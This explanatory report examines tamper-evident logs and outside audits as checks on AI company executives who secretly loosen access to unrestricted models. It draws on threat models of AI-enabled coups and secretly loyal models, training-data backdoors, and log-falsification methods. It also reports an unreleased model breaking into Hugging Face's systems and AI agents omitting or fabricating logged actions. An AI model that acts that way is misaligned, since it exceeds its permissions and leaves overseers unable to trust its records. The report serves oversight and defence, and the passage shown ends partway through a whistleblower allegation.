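# Tamper-evident records and outside audits of changes to AI companies' access rules

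## Access rules at AI companies and the executives who can change them

Tamper-evident records and outside audits are two proposed checks on the people who run frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each company has an access policy, which consists of the written rules and system settings that determine who may use, copy or modify its models and the security controls around them. Senior executives can usually change that policy, often without anyone outside the company finding out. Both checks mainly address this secrecy. A tamper-evident record lets others detect a later alteration or deletion, though it does not prevent one. In an outside audit, an examiner from another organisation checks whether a company's controls work as it claims.

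### What an access policy covers

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document written to meet Californian and European law, lists the company's protections for weights it has not released: encryption, continuous monitoring, multi-factor login, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. Staff can also work with a model through a software interface, without receiving the weights. OpenAI says it limits this access to authorised personnel and reviews it regularly.

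The policy also determines who may use models without safety restrictions. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions, which lack most of this training and will help plan a cyberattack if asked. One reason they keep these versions is that researchers need to measure what a model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

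Access rules also matter for the code and data that shape the next model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity* that governments and companies have thought much less about secret changes to what a model learns than about the theft of weights. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a hidden trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. On that evidence, permission to write to a training set can matter as much as permission to copy a finished model.

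Monitoring settings determine which uses of a model the company watches, and who reads the results. OpenAI extended its monitoring after July 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, so someone with no bad intent would have a lasting reason to ask for less of it.

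### Who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets out how the company makes such decisions. It is OpenAI's main safety framework, a developer's published document on how it manages severe risks. "OpenAI Leadership", which the company defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions. Leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities, and members serve one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the panel. Amendments to the framework follow the same process, in which the panel recommends and leadership decides.

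The board of directors oversees all of this. One of its committees can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but only if it hears about it. The procedure centres on deployments of new or significantly changed models, so giving three people inside the company access to an existing model would probably not trigger a review.

These rules may not last. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Other companies' arrangements probably differ in detail. But METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed provisions for periodic updating among their shared features, so a company's policy normally allows the company to amend it.

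### Four kinds of loosening

A permission change is any grant, removal or exception that alters what a person or program is allowed to access. A loosening is a permission change that gives more people access, or allows access with fewer approvals or less monitoring. Executives can loosen access in four ways, some of which are much easier for an outsider to notice than others.

**Rewriting the policy** is the most visible way to change an access rule, at least where the policy is public. OpenAI once said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company replaced that rule. The April 2025 framework has no "medium" level, and it permits the release of a model with "High" capability once safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI published the new text with a list of changes, which allowed safety experts to debate whether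 it was better, and they disagreed. Anthropic also amended a published rule on security against insiders in 2025.

**Changing a setting** requires no new text. In July 2026 OpenAI suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the episode. The company then added evaluations and monitoring and let some staff back in, according to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026). A month later it tightened network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Most of these changes made access stricter, and the one that loosened it came with new precautions. But the company made all of them on its own authority,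 and the public learned of them because the company chose to disclose them.

**Granting an exception** leaves the rule in place for everyone else. Exceptions are routine in any large computer system, since an engineer repairing a failure may need access that nobody planned for. They become a problem when they have no end date, or when the person who benefits from an exception also approves it.

**Ceasing to enforce a rule** is the hardest of the four to see, because nobody changes anything. The quarterly review of access lists is delayed, or alerts go unread. Sometimes the people who used to read them have moved to other work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI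 denied having disbanded the team and said that research leaders for each risk area reported to its head of safety. That account doesn't suggest that enforcement lapsed, but it illustrates that executives ordinarily have the power to change who applies a rule without changing its wording, which a log of permission changes would not record.

### The threat from senior executives

Security teams have long worried about employees who sell files or spy, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about the chief executive. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the effects of advanced AI, they argue that one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. They think company leaders, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. Past coups needed many helpers, any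 of whom might refuse. AI systems able to replace soldiers, officials and programmers would remove that obstacle.

Access rules matter most to the part of the argument about what the three call exclusive access. When they wrote, many employees at AI companies could use models with few restrictions, and the public got a restricted version some months later. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer people use them. But the restrictions may not bind chief executives, who "could demand unrestricted access without monitoring", perhaps on the grounds that it makes them more productive or reduces legal liability. As AI systems take over the research, fewer human researchers will need access. Eventually, a handful of executives might control models that nobody else can use. They could then have those models train the next generation to secretly serve them, and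 governments and armies might buy the new models.

They recommend that security at AI companies be "robust against senior executives". To achieve this, they suggest that companies either offer unrestricted models only through interfaces that log and monitor use or require several people's permission to use them, and that different teams control different stages of development.

The argument is based on executives' formal powers and likely incentives, illustrated with invented scenarios, and it assumes AI far more capable than anything available in April 2025. Readers can reasonably disagree about how probable a coup is, but the case for monitoring executives' access does not depend entirely on that probability. An executive could also use an unrestricted model with strong hacking skills for a smaller aim, such as reading a competitor's email.

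### Preventing a loosening and revealing it

Preventing a loosening of access rules means making it impossible, or at least impossible for one person acting alone, while revealing it means making sure someone else finds out, whether or not that person can stop it.

Preventive controls work tolerably well against an engineer but less well against a chief executive, because the people who operate them owe him their jobs. He can appoint the head of security, or appoint whoever does. A rule that two people must approve each grant of access means little if the second person would lose their job for refusing. Forethought concedes much of this. It says that employees would find it hard to stop a determined executive even if they wanted to, and that a leader bent on seizing power could remove many of the proposed safeguards. It gives several reasons for building them anyway. Outside parties can keep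 some of them in place, as a government can through the terms of a contract. It is also harder to find an excuse for removing a control that takes up little of researchers' time. Finally, many people who would abuse power are opportunists, who might misuse access they already have but never think of breaking through a safeguard to get it. That last reason is plausible, but it is a guess about character, and it doesn't apply to an executive who has already decided to abuse his power.

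Absolute prevention also has a drawback, because the same authority that can open access on a Friday night was used to shut it off in July 2026. A company could let executives tighten rules alone and require outside consent for every loosening, but it would then need that consent to give engineers access during an emergency.

Revealing a change to the access rules is less demanding than preventing it, because the executive keeps the power to make the change and loses only the secrecy. That loss might be enough to deter him. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson imagined a company that wanted to train a secretly loyal model but had to worry about leaving evidence. Someone might keep the weights and run a better test on them five years later, or records of the training data might survive. He thought that, for a long time, the company might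 conclude that it "seems like you might get caught".

Davidson contrasted this with a head of state who gathers power openly and offers a respectable reason at each step. The prospect of exposure does not trouble him because he has nothing to hide. The same is true of a chief executive who would willingly defend his access to the board. In the AXRP interview, Davidson also pointed out that AI companies have exclusive access to their own models by default, without any plot. Detection deters people who need secrecy, but it is an open question how many of the dangerous cases involve it.

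A tamper-evident record that outsiders check could also help staff question unusual orders. An administrator who receives an odd order from a senior executive has little basis for challenging it, since it may well be legitimate. If outsiders will see the entry, the administrator can point that out and ask for proper approval without accusing anyone. OpenAI allows any employee to report a suspected violation of its Preparedness Framework, but the employee has to notice it first, and it helps to have evidence to show someone else.

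A record can also serve as evidence months or years later, when a new board, a court or a regulator wants to know what happened, but only if it covers the events in question. Forethought proposes that companies compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and store it in several places. If anyone alters the weights, the fingerprint no longer matches. It stays the same if an executive merely uses or copies the model, so a company needs a history of permissions to show who had access.

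### The example grant

One Friday night, the chief executive of a hypothetical AI company has an administrator give him and two aides lasting access to an unrestricted model. The written policy does not allow this, but the company amends it a week later to permit the access.

The example grant involves more than one kind of loosening. On Friday the administrator changes a setting, which for a week amounts to an exception that nobody independent has approved. Then the company rewrites the policy. If the staff who review access lists notice three new names and let them pass, enforcement has lapsed too. By the second Friday the rules and the settings agree again, so an auditor who compares them in the third week will find nothing wrong. The dates reveal the problem, because they show that the access was granted before the policy permitted it.

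OpenAI's published commitments suggest that the public would see little of this. The company promises to publish material updates to its Governance Framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so an amendment made a week after the grant could appear as late as 37 days after the grant. More probably, the amendment would never be published, because the rule the chief executive broke would be in an internal document. The public document limits interface access to "authorized personnel", and a chief executive with the power to authorise himself and two aides would comply with that limit by doing so.

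Whether anyone could hold him to account depends on four questions.

1. **Is there a record of the grant?** OpenAI promises detailed logs for access to unreleased weights. Of interface access, the kind in the example, it says only that provisioning "may be monitored and logged".
2. **Can anyone alter the record unseen?** An executive who can order the grant can presumably order the administrator to delete the entry, or to date the amendment eight days earlier.
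3. **Does an outsider learn of it?** A complete and accurate log is of limited use if only the chief executive's subordinates can read it.
4. **Can and will that outsider act?** An auditor may have no power beyond writing a report, and may want the company's business next year. A regulator may have the power and still hesitate to use it against a company on which its own government relies.

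## How an append-only log exposes altered or deleted entries

An append-only log is a record that people can add entries to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without detection. The company that keeps the log can still edit the file, but a checkpoint, which is a short signed summary of the log's entire contents at one moment, can expose the edit. If someone outside the company already holds a checkpoint, any later change to the entries it covers will create a mismatch with the log that the company can't repair.

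*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the party that writes and signs the log is untrusted. This is close to the case of an AI company whose chief executive wants to hide something, whereas many designs for secure records assume an honest record-keeper and a dishonest intruder. A log is tamper-evident only if someone examines it, so Crosby and Wallach's design requires at least one honest auditor.

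### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, and the methods below rely on that.

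In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) used hashes to settle disputes about documents' dates. An inventor could once prove they had an idea first with a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages made tampering visible, but digital files have no such pages. The inventor could deposit a copy of a file with a time-stamping service, but the service might read it, lose it, or conspire with a customer to give a document a false date. Sending only the hash keeps the document private. To prevent false dates, Haber and Stornetta had the service include data from each certificate in the next one. The service then can't back-date a document, because it has already issued the certificates that would have to contain the document's hash.

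The chief executive in the example grant would face the same obstacle if he back-dated his policy amendment. In a linked record, he would have to insert it before an entry that already contains data from the actual previous entry.

A log that links its entries in this way is a hash chain. Each entry carries the hash of the entry before it:

```
p(i) = H( e(i−1) )
```

Here H is the hash function, e(i−1) is the whole previous entry, including the hash stored in it, and p(i) is the hash stored in entry i. If an administrator edits entry six, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry seven. The administrator can correct entry seven, but this changes entry seven's hash, so they must also correct entry eight and every entry after it.

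A plain hash chain is weakest at its last entry. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a log for the actions of AI agents and edited it at ten positions among 10,000 entries. A plain hash chain exposed nine of the ten edits but missed the edit to the final entry, because no later entry carried that entry's hash. The example grant would be the final entry on Friday night, and it might remain so until somebody changed another permission on Monday.

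Chains are also slow to check. Confirming an old entry against the latest hash requires all the data in between, which Crosby and Wallach put at around 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million entries.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines hashes in pairs instead of linking them in a line. Crosby and Wallach adapted it to logs that keep growing. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses nearly the same structure. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, wrote the original standard, known as RFC 6962. In 2021 Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, replaced it with RFC 9162, which lets each log choose its hash function but keeps the same two formulas:

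```
leaf hash = H( 0x00 ‖ entry )
node hash = H( 0x01 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash )
```

The symbol ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The byte 0x00 marks the input as an entry, and 0x01 marks it as a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

The software hashes each entry to get a leaf, hashes neighbouring leaves together to get nodes, and continues upwards until only one hash, the root, remains. When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the standard splits them at the largest power of two below the total. A six-entry tree has four entries on its left side and two on its right.

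To make a checkpoint, the company signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. Anyone with the company's public key can confirm the signature, so the company can't easily disown the checkpoint later.

### The example grant as entry six

Suppose the hypothetical company logs its permission changes in a Merkle tree, and Friday's grant to the chief executive and his two aides is entry six. At midnight the software sends an outsider a checkpoint that covers six entries. Over the next week the log gains entry seven, which removes a departing engineer's access, and entry eight, which records the amended policy. The tree now looks like this:

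```
                    R8
                /        \
              A            D
        (entries 1–4)    /   \
                        B     C
                       / \   / \
                     h5  h6 h7  h8
```

The leaf hashes of entries five to eight are h5 to h8, and A is the hash that summarises entries one to four. R8 is the root of the eight-entry log. The outsider holds R6, the root of the six-entry log. The formula for node hashes gives:

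```
R6 = H( 0x01 ‖ A ‖ B )
D  = H( 0x01 ‖ B ‖ C )
R8 = H( 0x01 ‖ A ‖ D )
```

An **inclusion proof** confirms that a particular entry is in the log a checkpoint summarises. Suppose an auditor has the eight-entry checkpoint and wants to confirm that the grant, entry six, is in the log. The company provides the text of the entry and the hashes h5, C and A. The auditor then does four things.

1. Hash the text to get h6.
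2. Combine h5 and h6 to get B.
3. Combine B and C to get D.
4. Combine A and D, and compare the result with R8.

If the values match, the text is the sixth entry in that log. The auditor has not needed to read any other entry.

A **consistency proof** shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. The outsider, who has R6 and has just received R8, gets the hashes A, B and C from the company. Combining A and B should give R6. Combining B and C, and then combining A with the result, should give R8. If both match, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because A and B cover those entries and are used in both calculations.

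Suppose the chief executive has the administrator replace entry six with something harmless, such as the renewal of an engineer's access. The new text has a different leaf hash, so B changes to B\* and the root changes to R8\*. The company signs R8\* and sends it out. An inclusion proof for the harmless entry will succeed, and an auditor who has only the new checkpoint will not notice the replacement.

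The consistency proof will fail unless the company can find two different inputs with the same hash. The company needs the original B to reproduce the outsider's R6 and B\* to reproduce R8\*, but the proof can include only one of them. Deleting the grant doesn't help either, because the old entry seven would move up to sixth place and change B.

A failed proof shows that something in the first six entries has changed, but not which entry changed or what it used to contain. A software fault might have the same effect, so the company could still explain itself. But whoever heard the explanation would have two signed checkpoints that can't both describe the same append-only log.

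Proofs grow slowly because each doubling of the log adds only about one hash. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The standard by Laurie and colleagues limits a consistency proof for a log of that size to 21 hashes. A company that made 1,000 permission changes a day would take almost three years to reach a million entries. For their log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach needed a 3-kilobyte proof instead of the 800 megabytes.

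### What the holder of the signing key can do

The outsider caught the replacement because R6 had left the company before anyone changed the log. If no checkpoint had left before the second Friday, the company would have had sole control of the entries, the software and the signing key. It could have dropped the grant, rebuilt the whole tree and signed new checkpoints with any dates it liked, and all the proofs would have succeeded. Rebuilding takes little time: a prototype log for decisions about AI requests, described in Beshane's *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds. The new signatures would show only which key made them. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI systems' decisions, acknowledges that the holder of a key can put a valid signature on a false report.

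Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a version of this attack by recording a false branch from each of ten points in their log. Without an outside reference, both the original and the false branches passed every check. All ten false branches failed when compared with roots that the team had already published elsewhere.

The delay before a checkpoint leaves the company therefore matters a great deal. If the company sends one each midnight, an executive who grants access at 9 p.m. has three hours to erase the entry. Sending a checkpoint after every entry would nearly eliminate that delay. Catching a company that shows different histories to different people takes several outsiders who compare the checkpoints they have received.

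Another way to limit what a captured key can do is to keep destroying it. In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a logging machine that shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the logging machine uses its current key to compute an authentication code over the log so far. It then replaces the key with the key's hash and erases the old one:

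```
A(j+1) = H( A(j) )
```

Running a hash function backwards is impractical, so an intruder who seizes the machine after it has done this step for entry six gets the key for entry seven but can't forge codes for the first six entries. The trusted machine, which still has the starting key, can recompute all the later keys and check each code. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity in a 1997 report, and logs that have it are now usually known as forward-secure.

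Storing old codes unencrypted can undo the log's protection. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) explains how an intruder could delete the most recent entries and restore the code that was current before they were added, so that the shortened log appears complete. Nitro, the paper's own system, encrypts the codes it stores.

Forward security suits a break-in because the machine was uncompromised until the intruder arrived. Schneier and Kelsey accept that no method can protect the entries written afterwards. A chief executive, however, has had authority over the machine all along. If the company also holds the starting key, he can order staff to recompute every code from the beginning. To constrain him, the trusted machine would have to belong to someone he doesn't employ.

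### Write-once storage and outside timestamps

A checkpoint can reveal that an entry is missing, but it can't restore it. Schneier and Kelsey point out that preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout, because no cryptographic method can do it. They mention that Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

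A write-once copy would preserve the text of the example grant, including the names of the two aides, but how well depends on the product. Some write-once systems are ordinary hard disks with software that blocks overwriting, which an insider with full privileges and physical access can bypass. Even a disc that nobody can alter can go missing, or the company can write a second disc with different contents. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage good enough for internal audit. That seems right when the company is looking for a dishonest engineer, but much less so when the suspect can decide what happens to the disc.

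Outside timestamps make it harder to lie about dates. The company sends the hash of a checkpoint to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling and recording what AI agents do, applies these timestamps to its periodic checkpoints. It also provides for timestamps from authorities that meet EU legal requirements. These would give the checkpoints a legal presumption of integrity, so anyone who disputed one would have to produce evidence against it.

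If the company obtained a timestamp every night, a log rebuilt on the second Friday would have no valid timestamps from the week before. That would stop an executive who decided to hide the grant only after making it. But one who planned ahead could keep two logs from the first night, one with the grant and one without, and get both timestamped. The authority would have no reason to be suspicious because it receives only hashes. Haber and Stornetta saw a similar problem in their own scheme, where the only way left to cheat was to prepare a false chain long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

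Keeping two logs is riskier when the company must publish its checkpoints in one agreed place that everyone can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimated, from measured usage and assumed prices, that publishing one root for every 100 entries would cost $6,885 per 100,000 entries on the main Ethereum network, but only $2.30 on a network built on top of it. The main advantage of a blockchain is that the parties to a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. An AI company and its auditor usually can, and Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a timestamping authority or an independently run log may then be simpler and cheaper.

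### Publishing checkpoints without publishing entries

AI companies have good reason not to publish their permission changes, because the entries would include the names of people worth bribing or hacking, unreleased models, and the systems that hold those models. Checkpoints contain none of this information, so a company can publish them and show the entries only to an auditor under a duty of confidentiality. Anyone can then use consistency proofs to test the published checkpoints against each other.

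A checkpoint reveals the number of entries, so a close observer would learn that the company changed some permission on Friday night. A company that minded this could publish checkpoints at fixed hours or add blank entries.

Inclusion proofs can reveal more, including the text of a neighbouring entry. In the worked example, the auditor who checked entry six also received h5, the leaf hash of entry five. Entries in a permission log follow a set form, which makes them easy to guess. If the company has 2,000 employees, 50 models and three levels of access, and an entry names one of each, there are 300,000 possible texts. A laptop can hash them all in about a second and find the one that gives h5. Adding the time of the change, to the second, raises the number to about 26 billion for any given day, which a modern graphics card can still hash in less than a minute. Beshane also warns that a hash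 commits the company to a piece of data without necessarily keeping it secret.

The remedy is to add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

```
commitment = H( salt ‖ entry )
leaf hash  = H( 0x00 ‖ commitment )
```

The company generates a new salt for each entry and keeps it secret. Someone who correctly guesses the text of entry five can't confirm the guess without its salt. To disclose an entry, the company gives the auditor the text and the salt, and the auditor recomputes the leaf hash. The company can't substitute a different text, since it would need another combination of text and salt with the same hash.

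Companies can also hide part of an entry. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with hashes, so that an operator can disclose them later without storing personal data in bulk. An AI company could likewise publish that three people had received lasting access to an unrestricted model, but replace their names with salted hashes. This would give the public much more information than a bare checkpoint.

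Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each record that must stay wholly private with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But the keys for each batch come from one batch key, so anyone who obtains it, perhaps through a court order, can read the whole batch.

When entries are secret, an executive who can't alter entry six could instead order the administrator to destroy its text and salt. The checkpoints would still show that the log had a sixth entry, and the company would have to explain why it couldn't produce the entry, but the names and the terms of the grant might be lost. The outsider who keeps the checkpoints could prevent that loss by also holding an encrypted copy of the entries, provided someone else outside the company held the key.

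### Speed, storage and crashes

Hashing adds little time or storage to each log entry. The prototype from Bindschaedler and colleagues took about 48 microseconds to record an event, compared with about 20 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes per event instead of 272. They ran it on a single computer with mostly synthetic data, but a company would have to change permissions thousands of times a second before the difference mattered.

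Recording everything that happens on a computer is more demanding. Zhao and colleagues found that an earlier tamper-evident logger used between 15.9% and 895.1% as much processor time as the work it was recording. Under heavy load, existing systems lost up to 98% of their entries, whereas Nitro lost almost none. A log of permission changes doesn't need that capacity, but it shows only that the chief executive could use the unrestricted model. To find out what he did with the model, an investigator would need a record of use, which could be far larger.

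Crashes are a greater concern for a permission log. When a program writes an entry, the operating system may hold it in memory briefly before saving it to disk. If the power fails in that interval, the entry is lost. A Merkle tree can't reveal the loss, because no checkpoint yet covers the entry, and after a restart the shorter log passes every check. The access that the entry recorded may still be in effect, since the system that controls permissions is often on another machine. An insider could also cut the power deliberately to erase an entry.

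Beshane measured how much avoiding this slows the system. When the prototype replied before saving each record to disk, it handled 27,193 requests a second, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited for each save, it handled about 242 a second, with a typical delay of 16 milliseconds. A slowdown of more than a hundredfold would be a serious problem for a busy AI service, but it hardly matters for permission changes, because 242 a second is about 21 million a day and nobody will notice a 16-millisecond wait for access. The company can therefore require its systems to save each entry before granting access.

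Waiting for the disk to confirm each write doesn't protect against someone who later restores Thursday's backup, which is a shorter but valid log. Beshane excludes this attack from the prototype's guarantees. An outsider who has the company's signed six-entry checkpoint would catch it, because the restored log has only five entries.

For each record, the prototype also returns a signed receipt stating whether the record had reached the disk. An administrator who kept the receipt for the example grant could later demand to see the matching entry, even if no checkpoint had left the company that night. If the administrator had opened the access without submitting the change to the log, there would be no receipt and no entry to alter.

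## Getting every permission change into the log

If the administrator in the example grant never submits the change to the log, every hash will still match, and the outsider who keeps the checkpoints will find nothing wrong with the log.

Auditors distinguish between occurrence, which means that the events in a record happened, and completeness, which means that the record includes every event that happened. Hash chains and Merkle trees protect entries only after they are written, so they cannot ensure that the log is complete.

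Yue Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a company can't fix this by adding more cryptography to its own log. Suppose a company logs two independently approved grants of access but leaves out a third that nobody approved. The entries, signatures and checkpoints are identical to those it would have if the third grant had never happened, so any method of checking that reads only those records must reach the same verdict in both cases. Whether the verdict is that every grant had approval or that some grant lacked it, it would be false in one of the cases. A careful auditor can only answer that the records don't settle the question. The proof concerns AI agents that omit their own actions, but it applies equally to a company that omits permission changes.

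They also cite an experiment on the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. The experimenters injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log outside the software flagged all 28.

### What an entry has to contain

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes one log for both technical events and human decisions about a model. Every entry includes the time, the person or program that acted, the type of event and the model concerned. An approval also records the person responsible for the decision, the reason, the conditions and any supporting documents. A departure from the normal controls has its own type of entry, a risk waiver, which records a limit on the departure's duration or scope.

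Their scenarios involve a bank and a health system trying to reconstruct what an AI product was doing when something went wrong. A log of permission changes also needs the old and new settings, and the version of the policy in force at the time. Yue Zhao and colleagues treat the policy version as essential, because nobody can check a claim to have followed a policy without knowing which text it refers to. An honest entry for the example grant would look roughly like this:

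| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Time | Friday, 9 p.m. |
| Requested by | The chief executive |
| Approved by | Nobody else |
| Carried out by | The administrator, under a personal account |
| Who gains access | The chief executive and two named aides |
| Old setting | No access to the unrestricted model |
| New setting | Full use through the internal interface |
| Reason | "Executive review" |
| Expiry | None |
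| Policy in force | Version 11, with the hash of its text |

The last row prevents the company from making the grant look permitted by amending the policy a week later. The amended policy becomes version 12, but the grant stays tied to version 11, which did not permit it. The reason field is the least reliable because software can require an entry but can't tell whether it is true.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest that stricter versions of their scheme could require an approval to appear in the log before a deployment does. The same rule would flag the example grant at once. But in their demonstration software, people record approvals by running a command, so any approval or waiver that nobody enters is missing from the log. They write that a successful check shows that the timeline is complete "relative to the stored log".

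The company must also decide what counts as a permission change. If an administrator adds the two aides to a staff group that already has access to the model, they gain access without any change to the model's own settings. The log will also omit everyone who had access before it began, unless its first entry lists all existing permissions.

### Settings kept as reviewed code

A company can capture permission changes by not letting people make them directly on its live systems. Instead, it keeps its permissions in text files, and software applies them to those systems. To change a permission, one person edits a file and another reviews the edit. The file's history automatically records the old and new settings, the author, the reviewer and the time.

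Engineers call this practice infrastructure as code. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to require it for all new production infrastructure and to have its security team review infrastructure changes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes related measures in place by May 2025. For the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure, the company required a cryptographic signature on every change and extra reviews for some changes. It also made particular teams responsible for critical files.

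The weak point is the live system, because an administrator with direct access to it can change a setting without changing the file. If software compares the two every hour, the example grant will show up as a mismatch by 10 p.m. on Friday. The comparison catches this grant because the chief executive wants lasting access. If he needed only 20 minutes, the administrator might grant and remove the access between two comparisons.

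The company's own staff are also the first to see a mismatch. To avoid one, the chief executive would have to have the comparison switched off or the file changed as well, which requires a reviewer. Either step involves another person and probably leaves another trace.

### Approval by several people, and access in emergencies

Anthropic's report also describes a system that controls access to model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get authorisation from a second person at the time of the request. The permission ends automatically after a limited period. A system like this can produce a reliable record as a by-product, because the same software collects the approval and grants the access.

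The chief executive in the example wants to use unrestricted models through an interface, so the company would have to extend such a system from weights to that kind of use. The time limit would then make his plan much easier to notice. If each permission lasted eight hours, he and his aides would need about 750 of them to cover a year of 250 working days. The second approval would achieve less, since one of the aides might give it unless the rules excluded people who stood to benefit. Even an independent approver would probably be a subordinate. But as long as the system recorded the request, it would reveal the change whether or not the approver refused.

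Anthropic does not claim that these controls would stop its own leaders. Its security standard excludes "sophisticated insiders", which covers anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. This would include a chief executive who can request it. The company widened the exclusion in May 2025. Before then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

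Approval rules also need an emergency exception for outages. A sensible exception lets one person open access alone, closes it after perhaps an hour, alerts other people immediately and requires a written explanation the next day. This is the obvious way to make the example grant, since an outage on a Friday night is plausible. The chief executive would get access for an hour, but he would have to declare another emergency to get a second hour.

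The alert's usefulness depends on who receives it. If it goes only to a head of security whom the chief executive appointed, that person may not pass it on. A board committee or an outside auditor would be a better recipient. But people stop reading alerts that arrive every day, so the company would have to keep genuine emergencies rare. Anthropic's 2025 report listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do.

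### Records that another party keeps

A company runs all these controls on its own systems, and its chief executive can order staff to disable any of them. An outsider therefore needs a second record to check whether the log is complete. Yue Zhao and colleagues recommend naming a second writer to record each type of important action, then checking that every entry in either record has a match in the other.

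In their invented example, an AI agent's signed log passes every cryptographic check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway recorded four. A single discrepancy like this can disprove a company's claim. For example, the claim that every grant of access was approved would be false if a second record showed the chief executive's access starting on Friday and a complete record of approvals had no matching entry. Confirming the claim is much harder, because it requires a second record that would have caught any unapproved grant.

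The second writers in the example are other teams at the same firm. That suits an investigation of an agent or the team that runs it, but a chief executive is in charge of those teams too. For the example grant, another organisation should keep the second record, and many AI companies already use a cloud provider that could do this. Large providers log what their customers' administrators do, and customers can't switch off some of these logs, such as Google Cloud's record of permission changes.

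Such a log may still miss the grant. The provider records changes made in its own permission system, but an AI company may control access to its unrestricted models through software it wrote itself. Friday's change might then look like a routine database update or not appear at all. Shared accounts can also make it hard to tell which administrator made a change, just as the fourth email in the example remained unexplained because several people could have used the account that sent it.

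Companies that build their own data centres also lose the provider's record. Anthropic added goals for data centre security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap in October 2026 because it was doing more of its own construction. The roadmap also sets a target of 1 January 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. That could make it very difficult for an engineer to change a permission unnoticed, but the records would belong to the company whose leaders an outsider wants to check.

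### The allegation at the National Labor Relations Board

Daniel Berulis worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces the law on unions and unfair labour practices. In 2025 he alleged in a sworn declaration that the agency had received an order to keep no records of new accounts. The declaration, part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created that January.

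According to Berulis, an IT manager told him on 3 March that DOGE staff required accounts with the highest level of access, above that of the agency's own chief information officer. The manager also passed on an instruction not to log or record the creation of these accounts, so Berulis's evidence for that instruction is second-hand. Normally, staff who wanted privileged access had to give a reason and get approval, and the most powerful role Berulis could request lasted an hour at most. The agency also had limited roles designed for auditors, but Berulis said that using them instead "was not open to discussion".

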